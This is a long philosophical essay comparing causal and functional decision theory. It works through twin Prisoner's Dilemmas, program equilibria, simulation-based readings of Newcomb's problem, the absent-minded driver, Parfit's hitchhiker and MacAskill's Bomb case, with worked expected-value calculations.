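Binmore (2007), in *Game Theory*, rejects the argument for cooperating with a twin. The argument is that two rational people facing the same problem will do the same thing, so Alice and Bob will either both cooperate or both defect. Since Alice prefers that both cooperate, she should cooperate. Binmore calls this "a correct analysis of the wrong game" because Alice and Bob choose independently in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If Bob's choice had to match Alice's, the game would have only one player, who would choose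 between a payoff of 3 for cooperating and 2 for defecting. Binmore accepts the argument for genetically identical twins if the question is which genetically determined behaviour best promotes fitness, but he says that this too is a one-player game.

He does not think a looser link would help, because any correlation between the choices means the players are not choosing independently. He also distinguishes correlated choices from correlated information. Alice and Bob might receive correlated private signals, but defecting would still be better for each of them whatever the signals were.

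Binmore finds the same mistake in arguments about voting. One vote almost never decides a national election, so pundits tell Alice to count the votes of everyone who thinks as she does. Together, 10,000 such people would be quite likely to decide the election. Binmore replies that these people will not stay at home just because Alice does. In a later chapter, *Why all the fuss?*, Binmore (2015) calls the analysis of the Prisoner's Dilemma "trivial" and asks why some scholars feel a need to deny the obvious.

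His reply is persuasive about voters. They may share Alice's opinions, but they have different habits, information and plans for the day, and a defender of FDT would have to show that their decisions depend on the same computation as hers. His reply is less persuasive about two copies of one program. They choose independently in the causal sense, since neither copy's choice affects the other's, but perhaps not in the statistical sense, since each choice is excellent evidence about the other.

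Binmore needs the statistical sense to exclude the copies from the Prisoner's Dilemma, but a CDT agent needs only the causal sense to justify defecting. The agent can treat the shared program like the lesion in the smoking case, as a common cause that correlates the two acts without either influencing the other. So a CDT agent will say that the copies are in a Prisoner's Dilemma and should defect, while Binmore's remarks imply that they are in a different game where cooperating is correct. His reply supports the modelling view but not CDT's advice to copies.

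Binmore has a further argument that Bob's choice can't follow Alice's. Bob is rational and only one of his two options is rational, so he will choose that one whatever Alice does. If cooperating were the rational choice, Alice could gain by defecting while Bob still cooperated. This argument works if Alice can do something her reasoning does not recommend. A program that simply does what its reasoning outputs cannot, and if its reasoning had come out differently, so would its copy's. Binmore assumes that Alice discovers the rational answer, whereas in FDT her deliberation settles it for both her and her copy.

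Binmore has argued that a player who cooperates cannot have been in a Prisoner's Dilemma, because payoffs only record what people would choose. As Lehtinen reports the argument, we give Adam the payoffs of the Prisoner's Dilemma if he would defect both when he knew that Eve had cooperated and when he knew that she had defected. To be consistent, Adam must then also defect when he does not know what Eve has done.

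Lehtinen objects that telling Adam what Eve has done changes the game. Lehtinen agrees that rational players defect, but thinks they do so because the dominance argument is compelling, and that the definition of the payoffs doesn't make cooperation impossible. An FDT agent can play the two games differently. Suppose an experimenter sets the copy's act by hand and tells the agent what it is. The agent will defect whichever act it is, because the copy's act no longer depends on the agent's procedure. By Binmore's test, the agent has the payoffs of the Prisoner's Dilemma, yet it cooperates when the copy runs freely. A critic may call this inconsistent, but can't explain the cooperation by hidden sympathy for the copy.

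### Writing the link into the game

Binmore's position implies that game theorists can handle linked players by including the link in the model. He does this in the Film Star Game, where each player openly and irrevocably adopts one of two dispositions, JOHN or CLINT. A JOHN always defects, while a CLINT cooperates with another CLINT and defects against anyone else.

| | Other adopts CLINT | Other adopts JOHN |
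|---|---|---|
| Adopt CLINT | 3, 3 | 2, 2 |
| Adopt JOHN | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |

CLINT is never worse than JOHN and is sometimes better, so two players who adopt it are in equilibrium. Binmore thinks this shows only that CLINT is rational in the Film Star Game. He also doubts that people can commit themselves so firmly or read each other so well, because if they could, nobody could play poker.

Computer programs don't have this difficulty. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, imagines players who submit programs to act for them. Each program can read the other's text before it chooses. One possible program does the following:

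1. Compare the other program's text with its own.
2. If they are identical, cooperate.
3. If they differ at all, defect.

*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* calls programs of this kind "CliqueBots". If both players submit one, they get 3 each. If one player submits anything else, the texts differ, so the other player's program defects and the player who deviated gets at most 2. Neither player can gain by changing only their own program. Tennenholtz calls such a combination a program equilibrium, which is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which the players choose programs.

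This result doesn't require FDT. A programmer who follows CDT and expects the other player to submit a CliqueBot will submit one too, because her program's text causes the other program to cooperate. But the same reasoning also supports other outcomes, such as mutual defection. If the other player submits a program that always defects, no program can earn her more than 2, so two such programs are also in equilibrium.

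Tennenholtz proved that a program equilibrium can yield any combination of payoffs that the players could reach through some choice of strategies in the original game, provided that each player gets at least as much as the others could hold them down to. In this game, that minimum is 2. For example, both players could submit the same program, which checks which player it is acting for and whether the other player's program is identical. If the programs match, it always cooperates for Alice but cooperates for Bob only 60% of the time. If they differ, it defects. Alice then gets 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.2 and Bob gets 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 4 = 3.4. Alice has no reason to switch programs, because Bob's would then defect and she would get at most 2. So equilibrium reasoning allows mutual cooperation but also allows other outcomes, whereas an FDT agent facing its copy compares only the payoff of 3 for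 mutual cooperation with the payoff of 2 for mutual defection.

CliqueBots are also fragile, since an extra space in one program would make both defect. LaVictoire, Barasz and colleagues (2014) showed that a natural class of agents can cooperate without being identical or nearly identical. Caspar Oesterheld proposed another solution in 2019, a program that cooperates outright with some small probability ε and otherwise simulates the other program's response to it and copies that response. The small chance of cooperating outright stops two such programs from simulating each other forever. Someone who submits an always-defecting program against it gets 4ε + 2 × (1 − ε) = 2 + 2ε, which is less than the 3 from mutual cooperation if ε is below 0.5. Copying a simulated response is closer to FDT's idea of a link than matching text is, because it depends on what the other program does rather than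 how it is written.

Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass keep the players' options the same but make the players "translucent", meaning that each thinks the others may notice if they change strategy and change theirs too. Suppose Alice and Bob both intend to cooperate, and Alice thinks that if she switched to defecting, Bob would find out with probability d and defect as well. Her expected payoff is 4 × (1 − d) + 2d = 4 − 2d if she switches and 3 if she cooperates, so she has no reason to switch if d is at least 0.5.

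Mutual defection can also be stable among translucent players. If Alice expects Bob to defect and thinks he would still defect if he noticed her switch to cooperating, she gets 2 by defecting and only 1 by switching. People may seldom be transparent enough for d to reach 0.5, and Binmore's remark about poker applies here too. Still, the example shows that a player with the standard payoffs can have a reason to cooperate, depending on what she believes would happen if she defected. For ordinary translucent players the reason is causal, because something about Alice reveals her choice to Bob, which can't happen between two copies in sealed rooms.

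### CDT agents that can read each other

A CDT agent may know everything about its copy's program and still defect. MIRI researchers studied such agents in the work on reflective oracles that Soares mentioned to his correspondent.

A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "If this program runs with access to the oracle, will it return 'cooperate' with a probability above x?" If the probability is exactly x, the oracle may answer at random, which prevents contradictions. For example, a program might query the oracle about whether it will itself cooperate with a probability above one half, and then do the opposite of the answer. If the oracle answers yes half the time, the program cooperates exactly half the time, so either answer is allowed.

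Each agent in the MIRI model uses the oracle to find out how likely the other is to choose each option, then chooses a best response in CDT's sense. Since both agents have correct beliefs and best-respond to them, they play a Nash equilibrium of the ordinary game. The Prisoner's Dilemma has only one, in which both defect. So two CDT agents can know each other's source code, and know that it is the same as their own, and still get 2 each.

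CliqueBots can also read each other's code, and each one's act depends directly on the other's text. A CDT agent instead uses the text to work out p, then keeps p fixed while comparing its options. Better information makes p more accurate, but defecting is still worth 1 more than cooperating.

This is a difficulty for the modelling view, which attributes the disagreement to missing details, because the CDT agents are not missing any detail about how the copy works. To make them cooperate, we would have to add that if one had cooperated, the other would have too. Binmore's one-player game adds this by treating the copies as a single player. All expected-utility maximisers who accept this model will compare 3 with 2, so they will agree, as the counterfactual view predicts.

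Defenders of the strategy view can say that the CDT and FDT agents have the same payoffs, code and information, and still act differently. Binmore's objection is that copies are not in a Prisoner's Dilemma. But the copies are separate machines with their own payoffs, and neither affects the other. If game theorists mean only this by choosing independently, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma and Soares's example stands. If the choices must also be statistically independent, it is a different game, and the two sides need another way to decide what one machine may suppose about the other.

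Changing who makes the decision can also change CDT's advice. Suppose a programmer who follows CDT has to write one program for both machines and wants the first machine to do well. Her program will cause both acts, so she makes it cooperate. If she instead gives each machine a copy of her own way of deciding, each copy will reason that it can affect only its own act, and both will defect.

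## Would a CDT agent take one box if it might be the simulation?

A predictor who makes her forecast by running a copy of the agent turns Newcomb's problem into another game between copies. If the copy can't tell that it is a copy, then any agent looking at the two boxes should allow for the possibility that it is the copy. In that case the predictor has not yet filled the opaque box, and the agent's choice will cause her to fill it or leave it empty. So even a CDT agent may have a reason to take one box.

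Soares's correspondent in the MIRI exchange wanted details like how the predictor works to be specified. In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Emery Cooper, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer credit the argument to several people, including Neal and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who published a version in 2005.

### How likely must the simulation be?

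Suppose the agent gives probability p to being the copy and cares only about how much money the real player ends up with.

- If it is the copy, taking one box gets the real player $1,000,000 more than taking two.
- If it is the real player, taking one box means leaving $1,000 behind.

A CDT agent should therefore take one box if

p × $1,000,000 > (1 − p) × $1,000

which is true when p is above 1/1001, or just under 0.1%. At even odds, one-boxing is ahead by 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500.

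The CDT agent still reasons causally. If it is the copy, it holds fixed what the real player will do, and if it is the real player, it holds fixed what the copy did. It never supposes that one choice both fills the box and gives up the $1,000. An FDT agent does suppose this, so against a perfect predictor it compares $1,000,000 with $1,000, a difference of $999,000. This is twice the CDT agent's figure, because the CDT agent gives each effect a probability of one half.

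The predictor need not simulate the agent every time. Cooper and colleagues describe a predictor who tosses a coin. On tails she runs a copy of the agent and fills the box according to its choice, and on heads she fills the box at random, so she is right 75% of the time. To work out p, the agent must solve a version of Sleeping Beauty, a puzzle about someone who wakes once or twice depending on a coin toss and remembers no earlier waking. "Halfers" think facing the boxes is no evidence about the coin. They give tails a probability of 1/2 and split it equally between the copy and the original, so p is 1/4. "Thirders" count how many instances of the agent to expect in each position. Here the three positions (original after heads, original after tails, copy after tails) are equally common, so p is 1/3.

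Both answers are far above 1/1001, but the choice between them matters if the clear box holds more. With $400,000 in it, the gain from taking one box is as follows:

| | Gain from taking one box |
|---|---|
| Judged in advance | $750,000 − $650,000 = $100,000 |
| CDT, thirder | 1/3 × $1,000,000 − 2/3 × $400,000 = $66,667 |
| CDT, halfer | 1/4 × $1,000,000 − 3/4 × $400,000 = −$50,000 |

A CDT agent therefore needs the right beliefs about its location, as well as a predictor who runs copies, to match the best plan.

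### What must the agent care about?

The threshold assumes that a copy wants the real player to be rich. If the agent cares only about money that it will receive itself, and the predictor switches the copy off once she has made her prediction, the copy gains nothing by getting the box filled. The agent's choice then matters to it only if it is the real player, so it takes both boxes. But if the agent cares even a little about the real player's money, it may still take one box. When it is equally likely to be the copy or the real player, it should take one box if it values a dollar for the real player at more than a tenth of a cent for itself.

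The same assumption determines whether CDT recommends cooperating to the two machines in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose neither machine knows whether it is the first or the second, and both want the first to do well. If a machine cooperates, it lowers the first machine's payoff by 1 if it is the first, and raises that payoff by 2 if it is the second. At even odds the expected gain is 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, so a CDT agent cooperates. If each machine instead cares about its own payoff, cooperating lowers that payoff by 1 in either case, so a CDT agent defects.

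The agent also has to know what the copy is for. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* discusses Newcomb's Revenge, in which another predictor simulates the agent in the ordinary problem and pays the real agent $1 million only if the copy took both boxes. An agent that seems to face the ordinary problem might be a copy run by either predictor. If it thinks both are equally likely, the two chances of winning the $1 million cancel out, and the extra $1,000 favours taking both boxes. The post avoids such cases by assuming that the agent and its copies have accurate beliefs about which simulations exist.

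### The absent-minded driver

The original and the copy are like one person who makes a decision twice and doesn't remember the first time. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2024) studies *imperfect recall*, in which a player forgets information they once had. Game theorists call it *absent-mindedness* when the player can't tell whether they have been in the same situation before. One of the paper's examples is an AI system that developers test in simulation and that later has to act without knowing what it did in the test.

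The economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein introduced the standard case in 1997, and *The Absent-Minded Driver Problem Redux* (2017) revisits it. A driver sits in a bar planning his trip home. The highway has two exits that look the same, and at either one he won't remember whether he has already passed the other. Taking the first exit is worth 0 to him, taking the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1.

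He can't plan to do different things at the two intersections, but he can decide to continue with probability c whenever he reaches one. This plan is worth

(1 − c) × 0 + c(1 − c) × 4 + c² × 1 = 4c − 3c²

Always leaving is worth 0 and always continuing is worth 1. The best plan is to continue with probability 2/3, which is worth 4/3.

Now suppose he has adopted this plan and reaches an intersection. He is certain to reach the first and has a 2/3 chance of reaching the second, so a thirder gives them probabilities of 3/5 and 2/5. A CDT driver considers changing only his present choice and assumes that he will follow the plan at the other intersection. If he is at the first and continues, he can expect 1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1 = 2. So

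- leaving is worth 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 1.6;
- continuing is worth 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 1.6.

The options are worth the same, so he has no reason to abandon the plan. A halfer would assign a probability of 2/3 to being at the first intersection, which is the 1/3 chance that the trip ends there plus half of the 2/3 chance that it continues. He would then value leaving at 1.33 and continuing at 1.67, so he would depart from the plan.

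The driver can also go wrong by holding too little fixed. He might use the thirder's probabilities but assume that both of his choices will change together. He will then want to continue with probability 1/3, because he counts the effects of the same pair of choices once for each intersection he might be at. An FDT driver who evaluates the whole plan from the start avoids this, and doesn't need to know how likely he is to be at either intersection.

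Some game theorists have doubted that absent-mindedness is compatible with classical decision theory. *On the Foundations of Dynamic Games and Probability* (2025) recommends distinguishing the driver's story, which contains no contradiction, from the formal models used to analyse it.

### When does CDT accept the best plan?

Piccione and Rubinstein proved in general that if everything that depends on the agent's choice is an exact copy of the agent, a CDT agent with thirder beliefs can follow the best advance plan without wanting to deviate. The agent's gain from switching to an option is proportional to how fast the plan's value would rise if the plan shifted slightly towards that option. At the best plan, no small shift raises the value, so switching never looks better. For the driver, the value changes at a rate of 4 − 6c, which is zero when c is 2/3.

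However, a CDT agent may also be content with a bad plan. In the version that Tewolde and colleagues use, the driver faces up to three intersections and gets 6 for leaving at the third and nothing otherwise. Continuing with probability c at each intersection has an expected payoff of 6c²(1 − c), which is at most 8/9. But a CDT driver who expects always to leave at the first opportunity has no reason to change, because if he continued just this once, he would leave at the second intersection and still get nothing.

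Cooper and colleagues give an example in which CDT permits even the worst plan. Dorothea and her twin Theodora play a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3 for mutual cooperation, 2 for mutual defection, 5 for defecting against a cooperator and 0 for cooperating against a defector. Theodora has to decide twice, with no memory of the first time, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Her choices depend on Dorothea's as if, on each occasion, she ran three copies of Dorothea and followed the majority with probability 5/6. Dorothea therefore counts six copies and one original, and gives herself a 1/7 chance of being the original. Three plans are then stable under CDT:

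| Probability that Dorothea cooperates | Value of the plan |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.08 |
| About 0.36 | 1.68 (the worst possible) |
| About 0.88 | 2.19 (the best possible) |

An agent that chooses the best plan directly, as FDT recommends, doesn't face this difficulty. The difficulty also doesn't arise in Newcomb's problem with one perfect copy, because the gain from one-boxing is the same whatever the agent expects its other instance to do.

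Cooper and colleagues also extend the theorem to predictors and twins who are not copies. They can always construct beliefs that make the best plan stable under CDT if the other party's behaviour changes smoothly with the agent's probabilities and everyone randomises independently. If the behaviour can jump, they prove that no reasonable rule for forming beliefs always works. A reasonable rule, roughly, gives some probability to being each exact copy that might exist, and none to being in a situation that can't arise.

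Whether this supports the modelling view depends on whether the agent's beliefs are true. If the predictor really runs copies, an agent that thinks it may be one is correct. In the extended theorem, there may be no copies. Cooper and colleagues suggest that the agent could still identify with the prediction, because anything that will act exactly as it does should count as a copy. A defender of CDT can reply that an agent standing in front of two boxes is plainly not a prediction in someone else's mind. Anyone who accepts the suggestion comes close to FDT's view of the predictor, but expresses it as a belief about who they are.

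Combining CDT with compatible beliefs is also useful because a plan that is stable under CDT is generally easier to compute than the best plan. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) uses this combination for absent-minded decisions.

### What if the agent knows that it is not the copy?

Cooper and colleagues note that the approach fails if the twins in a Prisoner's Dilemma wear different coloured shoes and can tell from them which twin they are. A CDT twin will then defect, even though the colour of the shoes has no effect on how either twin reasons.

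The predictor might also announce that this is the real game. If she told the simulated copy the same thing, the announcement is no evidence that the game is real. If she tells only the real player, CDT and FDT agents will both take one box when they don't hear the announcement and two when they do. She will then wrongly predict that the real player takes one box, and the player will collect $1,001,000.

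A commenter on *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* argued that CDT and FDT must agree if the original and the copy have the same evidence and correct beliefs about the simulations. That is right for the simplest version of Newcomb's problem, but a predictor need not simulate anyone. She could read the agent's program and prove what it will return without running it. Her method then creates no copy that the agent could be, so p is 0 and a CDT agent takes both boxes. An FDT agent takes one box, because the result of her proof depends on what its procedure returns. The two theories therefore disagree even though the problem specifies exactly how she makes her prediction.

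### Must the predictor run the agent's algorithm?

MacAskill thinks most predictors would not simulate the agent. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, he imagines one who knows only that Scots tend to take one box and English people tend to take two. Another has painted the clear box green because green is the agent's favourite colour. These predictors can do better than chance without representing the agent's reasoning. On the most natural reading, FDT treats their success as a mere correlation and recommends taking both boxes, so it rarely recommends taking one box, the advice that was supposed to make it attractive.

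A commenter on *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* similarly argues that someone who judges from a stranger's face whether he will keep a promise isn't running the stranger's algorithm. The simulation argument doesn't help with such predictors, because they don't run copies of the agent. Cooper and colleagues add that if the predictor relies on the agent's genes, a CDT agent would commit to taking both boxes even if it could commit years in advance, unless it could commit before it was born.

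Defenders of FDT could accept that taking two boxes is right in these cases. MacAskill replies that the case for one-boxing never seemed to depend on whether the predictor runs a simulation. This is a good reply to people who take one box because one-boxers end up richer, since Scots who take one box also end up richer. It is less effective against people persuaded by the example of the two calculators, because their reason for one-boxing was always that the predictor computes the same function they do.

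MacAskill's next objection is that FDT's advice changes too abruptly. Suppose some physical condition makes people inclined to take one box and also, without anyone's involvement, causes money to appear in the opaque box. FDT recommends taking both boxes. Now suppose the money appears because somebody examines the condition, sees that it will lead to one-boxing and fills the box. FDT presumably recommends taking one. Many cases lie between these two, such as one where the person filling the box only half understands what they are doing. At some point a tiny physical change must reverse FDT's advice, which MacAskill finds very implausible.

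MacAskill also doubts that there is a fact about whether two things run the same algorithm. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when ours would not. The two calculators compute different functions if the sign means the same thing on both, but they compute the same function in different notation if the foreign sign means the opposite of ours. MacAskill thinks that the choice of interpretation is arbitrary, and that FDT's advice is therefore arbitrary too. On a loose enough interpretation, part of the US economy might match the agent's algorithm, and the agent would then have to imagine a different economy whenever it considered a different choice.

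### Pragmatic FDT

A variant from 2026, *pragmatic FDT*, tries to answer these objections without saying when two algorithms are the same. The agent follows four steps:

1. Find the act that CDT recommends and its expected utility.
2. Search for things in the world that probably match its own decision process, so that translating the inputs and outputs of one gives those of the other.
3. For each match, find the best plan on the assumption that adopting it also sets the matching process. Weight this by the probability that the match is real, and assume that otherwise the world ignores the plan.
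4. Adopt the best of these plans if it beats the CDT act, and otherwise do what CDT recommends.

Suppose a CDT agent expects the opaque box to be empty, so it values two-boxing at $1,000. If it then finds a possible match between itself and the predictor, and the match is real with probability m, one-boxing is worth m × $1,000,000. That is more than two-boxing is worth if m is above 1/1000.

The two calculators match because adding or removing a minus sign turns one's outputs into the other's, and the agent needs no deeper fact about them. The agent can look for matches by reading code, searching for inputs on which two processes differ, or checking a predictor's record. Nobody has found a match between a person's brain and the US economy that the person could exploit, so the agent ignores the possibility of one.

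The agent's choice depends on the predictor:

| Predictor | Choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Goes by nationality | Two boxes | The agent's decision doesn't set its nationality |
| Is a shrewd judge of people | Usually two boxes | Her instincts track the decision only loosely |
| Simulates the agent | One box | The simulation makes the same choice |
| Simulates an agent that can tell when it is in a simulation | One box in the simulation, two in reality | Only the simulated choice affects the forecast |

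The advice changes twice, first as the predictor becomes more sophisticated and then as the agent does. According to the proposal, this is correct because each change comes where an exploitable match appears or a better plan becomes possible. The weighting in the third step also makes the change less dramatic than MacAskill suggests. The probability of a match may rise gradually as the predictor improves. The choice changes where the two options are worth the same, as a CDT agent's does when p reaches 1/1001, so little is at stake near that point.

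This works for an agent that is unsure whether there is a match. But an agent could know every physical detail of each predictor in MacAskill's series and still have to decide whether a crude process counts as a match. Under pragmatic FDT, ordinary human standards determine when two processes do the same thing. His point about genes and nationality is also correct under pragmatic FDT, and two agents can choose differently against the same predictor because only one of them has found the match.

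Pragmatic FDT starts from CDT's answer, but it can still recommend a different choice from the one made by a CDT agent with accurate beliefs about its copies. On the road with three intersections, a pragmatic FDT driver can recognise that he will decide the same way at each and adopt the plan worth 8/9. The CDT driver changes only one choice at a time, so he may keep leaving at the first intersection and get nothing.

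## What if the agent can see what was predicted?

In most of the cases so far, the agent chose without knowing what the predictor had done, so each side could accuse the other of using the wrong probabilities for what was in the box. Cases where the agent can look into the box are the hardest for the modelling view, because CDT and FDT still recommend opposite choices even though there are no such probabilities left to dispute.

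### Two glass boxes

In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the agent sees $1,000 in one glass box and $1,000,000 in the other. A CDT agent compares $1,001,000 with $1,000,000 and takes both boxes. An EDT agent also takes both, because it can already see the million, so leaving the $1,000 would give it no further evidence about what that box contains. An FDT agent takes only the million.

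The exact rule for filling the box matters here. Suppose the predictor simply tries to forecast how many boxes the agent will take. An agent might plan to take both boxes if it sees the million and only one if it doesn't, and will then prove her wrong whatever she does. In *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, a conversation between researchers at MIRI and the funder Open Philanthropy, MIRI's Abram Demski says that people who think in terms of acts instead of policies can easily conclude that the problem isn't well defined. It is well defined under the rule given earlier, by which she fills the box only if she expects the agent to take one box on seeing the million. If she is right about that 99% of the time, the agent's four strategies have these values:

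| If the box is full | If the box is empty | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Take one | Take both | $990,010 |
| Take one | Take one | $990,000 |
| Take both | Take both | $11,000 |
| Take both | Take one | $10,010 |

Under the best strategy, the agent takes both boxes if the million is missing, because what it would do in that case doesn't affect the forecast.

Letting the agent see what was predicted doesn't resolve the disagreement, though Soares's correspondent was right that such details matter. A CDT agent can accept every figure in the table and still take both boxes when it sees the million, because it then knows which situation it is in. Schwarz objects that FDT treats what the agent can see as irrelevant, since an agent looking at a million dollars still asks what the box would contain if FDT recommended taking both. In the exchange that MIRI published, Soares replies that he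 wants to be the kind of agent that sees two full boxes.

An EDT agent would pay not to see the prediction. If it put on a blindfold before the predictor made her forecast, it would face the original problem, where it takes one box and expects $990,000. Without the blindfold it expects $11,000, so it would pay up to $979,000 for the blindfold. Yudkowsky and Soares count it as an advantage of FDT that its agents never put a negative value on information.

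### Parfit's hitchhiker

Yudkowsky and Soares treat the transparent problem as equivalent to a case named after the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man is dying in the desert. A driver will take him to the city if he agrees to withdraw $1,000 there and give it to her. She can't make him pay once they arrive, but she is very good at reading people and drives only those she expects to pay.

Suppose that being left behind is as bad for him as losing $1,000,000, and that the trip costs her $100 in fuel and time. The game tree is then:

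- The driver leaves him. He loses $1,000,000 and she gets nothing.
- The driver takes him to the city, where he chooses:
  - He pays. He loses $1,000 and she gains $900.
  - He keeps his money. He loses nothing and she loses $100.

Game theorists usually solve such a tree by backward induction, starting with the last decision and working back. In the city, the man is $1,000 better off if he keeps his money, so a rational man who cares only about these payoffs will keep it. The driver foresees this and leaves him in the desert. A CDT agent reasons the same way at the cash machine, since nothing it does there can affect whether the driver picked it up.

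If she is right 99% of the time about what he would do in the city, his two strategies have these values:

- paying is worth 0.99 × (−$1,000) + 0.01 × (−$1,000,000) = −$10,990;
- keeping the money is worth 0.99 × (−$1,000,000) + 0.01 × $0 = −$990,000.

An FDT agent therefore pays. With these figures, the problem is exactly equivalent to the one with glass boxes. If we add $1,001,000 to each of the man's payoffs, he gets $1,000,000 for paying, $1,001,000 for keeping his money and $1,000 for being left behind. In the glass-box problem, these are the payoffs for, respectively, taking only the million, taking both full boxes, and taking both boxes when the million is missing.

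A binding contract to pay would remove the disagreement. A CDT agent in the desert would sign one if it could, because signing would cause the driver to give it a ride. It would give up as much as $989,000 for the chance to sign. An FDT agent pays as if it had signed, even when no contract is available.

CDT and FDT agents can accept the same tree and still act differently at the cash machine. A defender of the modelling view might say that there are two trees. In the first, the man chooses a plan and the driver responds to it, so he should plan to pay. In the second, he chooses at the cash machine, so he should keep his money. But if he can still change his mind at the cash machine, the first tree must also include that choice. A CDT agent will then abandon the plan to pay, and an FDT agent will carry it out.

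Like FDT, backward induction evaluates decisions that the players may never reach. The philosopher Ben Levinstein, Soares's co-author on *Cheating Death in Damascus*, made this comparison about XOR blackmail. But backward induction starts with the man already in the city and finds the best choice from there, while FDT accounts for how his plan for the city affects his chance of getting there.

Many people's feeling that the hitchhiker should pay may owe little to FDT. He made a promise, and the driver saved his life. If breaking his word would bother him more than losing $1,000, he would pay under CDT too. Schwarz makes a similar point about blackmail. Someone too proud to pay would rather be exposed, so refusing is rational for them under CDT, and blackmailers who know this will leave them alone. Schwarz would therefore build a successful agent by giving a CDT agent suitable preferences.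 This wouldn't help with the glass boxes, but he thinks such situations practically never arise.

### Bomb

MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* describes a case called Bomb, in which an agent, the last person in the universe, must take one of two open boxes. Left is free but contains a live bomb that will burn the agent to death. Right is empty and costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated the agent and put a bomb in Left if she predicted the agent would take Right, but left it empty if she predicted Left. She errs only once in a trillion trillion (10²⁴) cases. She left a note saying that she predicted Right and therefore put the bomb in Left. The agent knows that nobody will ever predict the agent's choices again.

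CDT and EDT agents pay the $100. To find FDT's advice, write D for the amount of money that would be as bad to lose as dying in this way. The two strategies for responding to a visible bomb then have these expected costs:

- taking Right costs about $100;
- taking Left costs D with probability 1/10²⁴, or D/10²⁴ on average.

An FDT agent takes Left if D/10²⁴ is less than $100. It therefore takes Left unless it considers death worse than losing $10²⁶, which is about a trillion times what the world economy produces in a year. For someone who values their life at $10 million, a policy of taking Left has an expected cost of a tiny fraction of a cent. If 10²⁴ people adopted this policy, on average one of them would find a bomb and die, and the others would each save $100.

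Once the bomb is in view, the agent is choosing between losing D and losing $100, so Right is better if its life is worth more than $100. The two standards compare as follows in the three cases:

| | Judged ex ante | Judged ex post |
|---|---|---|
| Glass boxes, million visible | Leave the $1,000: $990,010 against $11,000 | Take both: $1,001,000 against $1,000,000 |
| Hitchhiker, in the city | Pay: −$10,990 against −$990,000 | Keep the money: $0 against −$1,000 |
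| Bomb, bomb visible | Take Left: −D/10²⁴ against −$100 | Take Right: −$100 against −D |

Bomb also doesn't specify what the simulated agent saw, which a commenter on MacAskill's post asks about. If the simulated agent saw an empty Left box, it would have taken Left, so a real agent that sees a bomb must be facing the predictor's rare mistake. The real agent's response to the bomb then doesn't affect the prediction, and even a defender of FDT can take Right. FDT recommends Left only if the simulated agent also saw a bomb.

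A CDT agent still takes Right, even if it thinks it might be the simulation. If it expects to take Right, the simulated agent and the real one will both see a bomb, so it should think itself equally likely to be either. Taking Left would save the real agent $100 if the one choosing is the simulation, and would kill the real agent otherwise. So the argument that led a CDT agent to take one box in the previous section doesn't lead it to take Left. Bentham's Bulldog rejects that argument because we can stipulate that the simulation isn't conscious, and the agent then knows that it is not the simulation.

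The ex ante figure also depends on complete trust in the predictor. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the predictor is a fraud who always plants a bomb. A policy of taking Left then carries at least that chance of death, which is an expected loss of $1,000 for someone who values their life at $10 million, so Right is better even ex ante. It is hard to imagine evidence that could support an error rate of 1 in 10²⁴, so some of our reluctance to take Left may come from doubts that the story rules out.

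### Verdicts and replies

MacAskill thinks Bomb shows that FDT violates a basic principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this principle, an agent that is certain about the state of the world and what each option will yield should choose the option that yields the most. He considers FDT's advice here less plausible than even the worst recommendations of CDT or EDT.

Soares gave his correspondent no example in which the two sides would still choose differently once the problem specified the outcome of each option. Bomb seems to be one, because MacAskill states what will happen if the agent takes either box, and FDT still recommends the box that will kill the agent. This is a difficulty for the counterfactual view, which implies that the two sides will agree once the outcomes are specified. A defender of FDT can say that there would have been no bomb if the agent's procedure had returned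 "Left". But a CDT agent can accept this and reply that it gives no reason to take a box that does contain a bomb.

Schwarz calls FDT's advice "insane" in similar cases. In his example, someone can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1. The blackmailer is extremely reliable at predicting who will pay, and the victim is certain never to face such a demand again. As in the earlier blackmail case, FDT advises the victim to refuse. Schwarz replies that the demand has already arrived, so avoiding blackmail is no longer an option. He admits, though, that neither side can prove its judgement from premises the other accepts.

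Bentham's Bulldog imagines that everyone is asleep and a predictor wakes only those who she thinks will painfully cut off a leg thirty years later, for no further benefit. She is right 99.9% of the time. Under FDT, someone who has been awake for thirty years should cut off the leg. Bentham's Bulldog finds this crazy, because cutting it off cannot make them any more likely to have woken up. The case has the same structure as the hitchhiker's, with a leg in place of the $1,000. Anyone who thinks the hitchhiker should pay purely because people who pay get rescued has to explain why the woken person shouldn't cut off the leg.

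In a comment on MacAskill's post, Demski argues that taking Left is optimal according to the probabilities that define the problem. He thinks a decision problem should specify how agents come to face it, and that we should judge agents by how they do over that whole process. In Bomb, the process begins with a prediction, and people who would take Left almost never find a bomb. He grants that MacAskill describes the problem from a later point, after the agent has seen the bomb.

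MacAskill objects that judging choices by earlier probabilities gives silly results. Suppose someone expects to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus, but tastes both and finds that she prefers hummus. By her earlier probabilities, it seems that she should still choose avocado. Demski answers that those probabilities apply to strategies. Even before the tasting, "choose whichever I turn out to like" had a higher expected value than "choose avocado". This resolves the sandwich example, because the best strategy usually involves using what the agent learns. Judging strategies by earlier probabilities and judging choices by updated ones lead to different actions only in special cases, such as when somebody has predicted how the agent would respond to what it sees.

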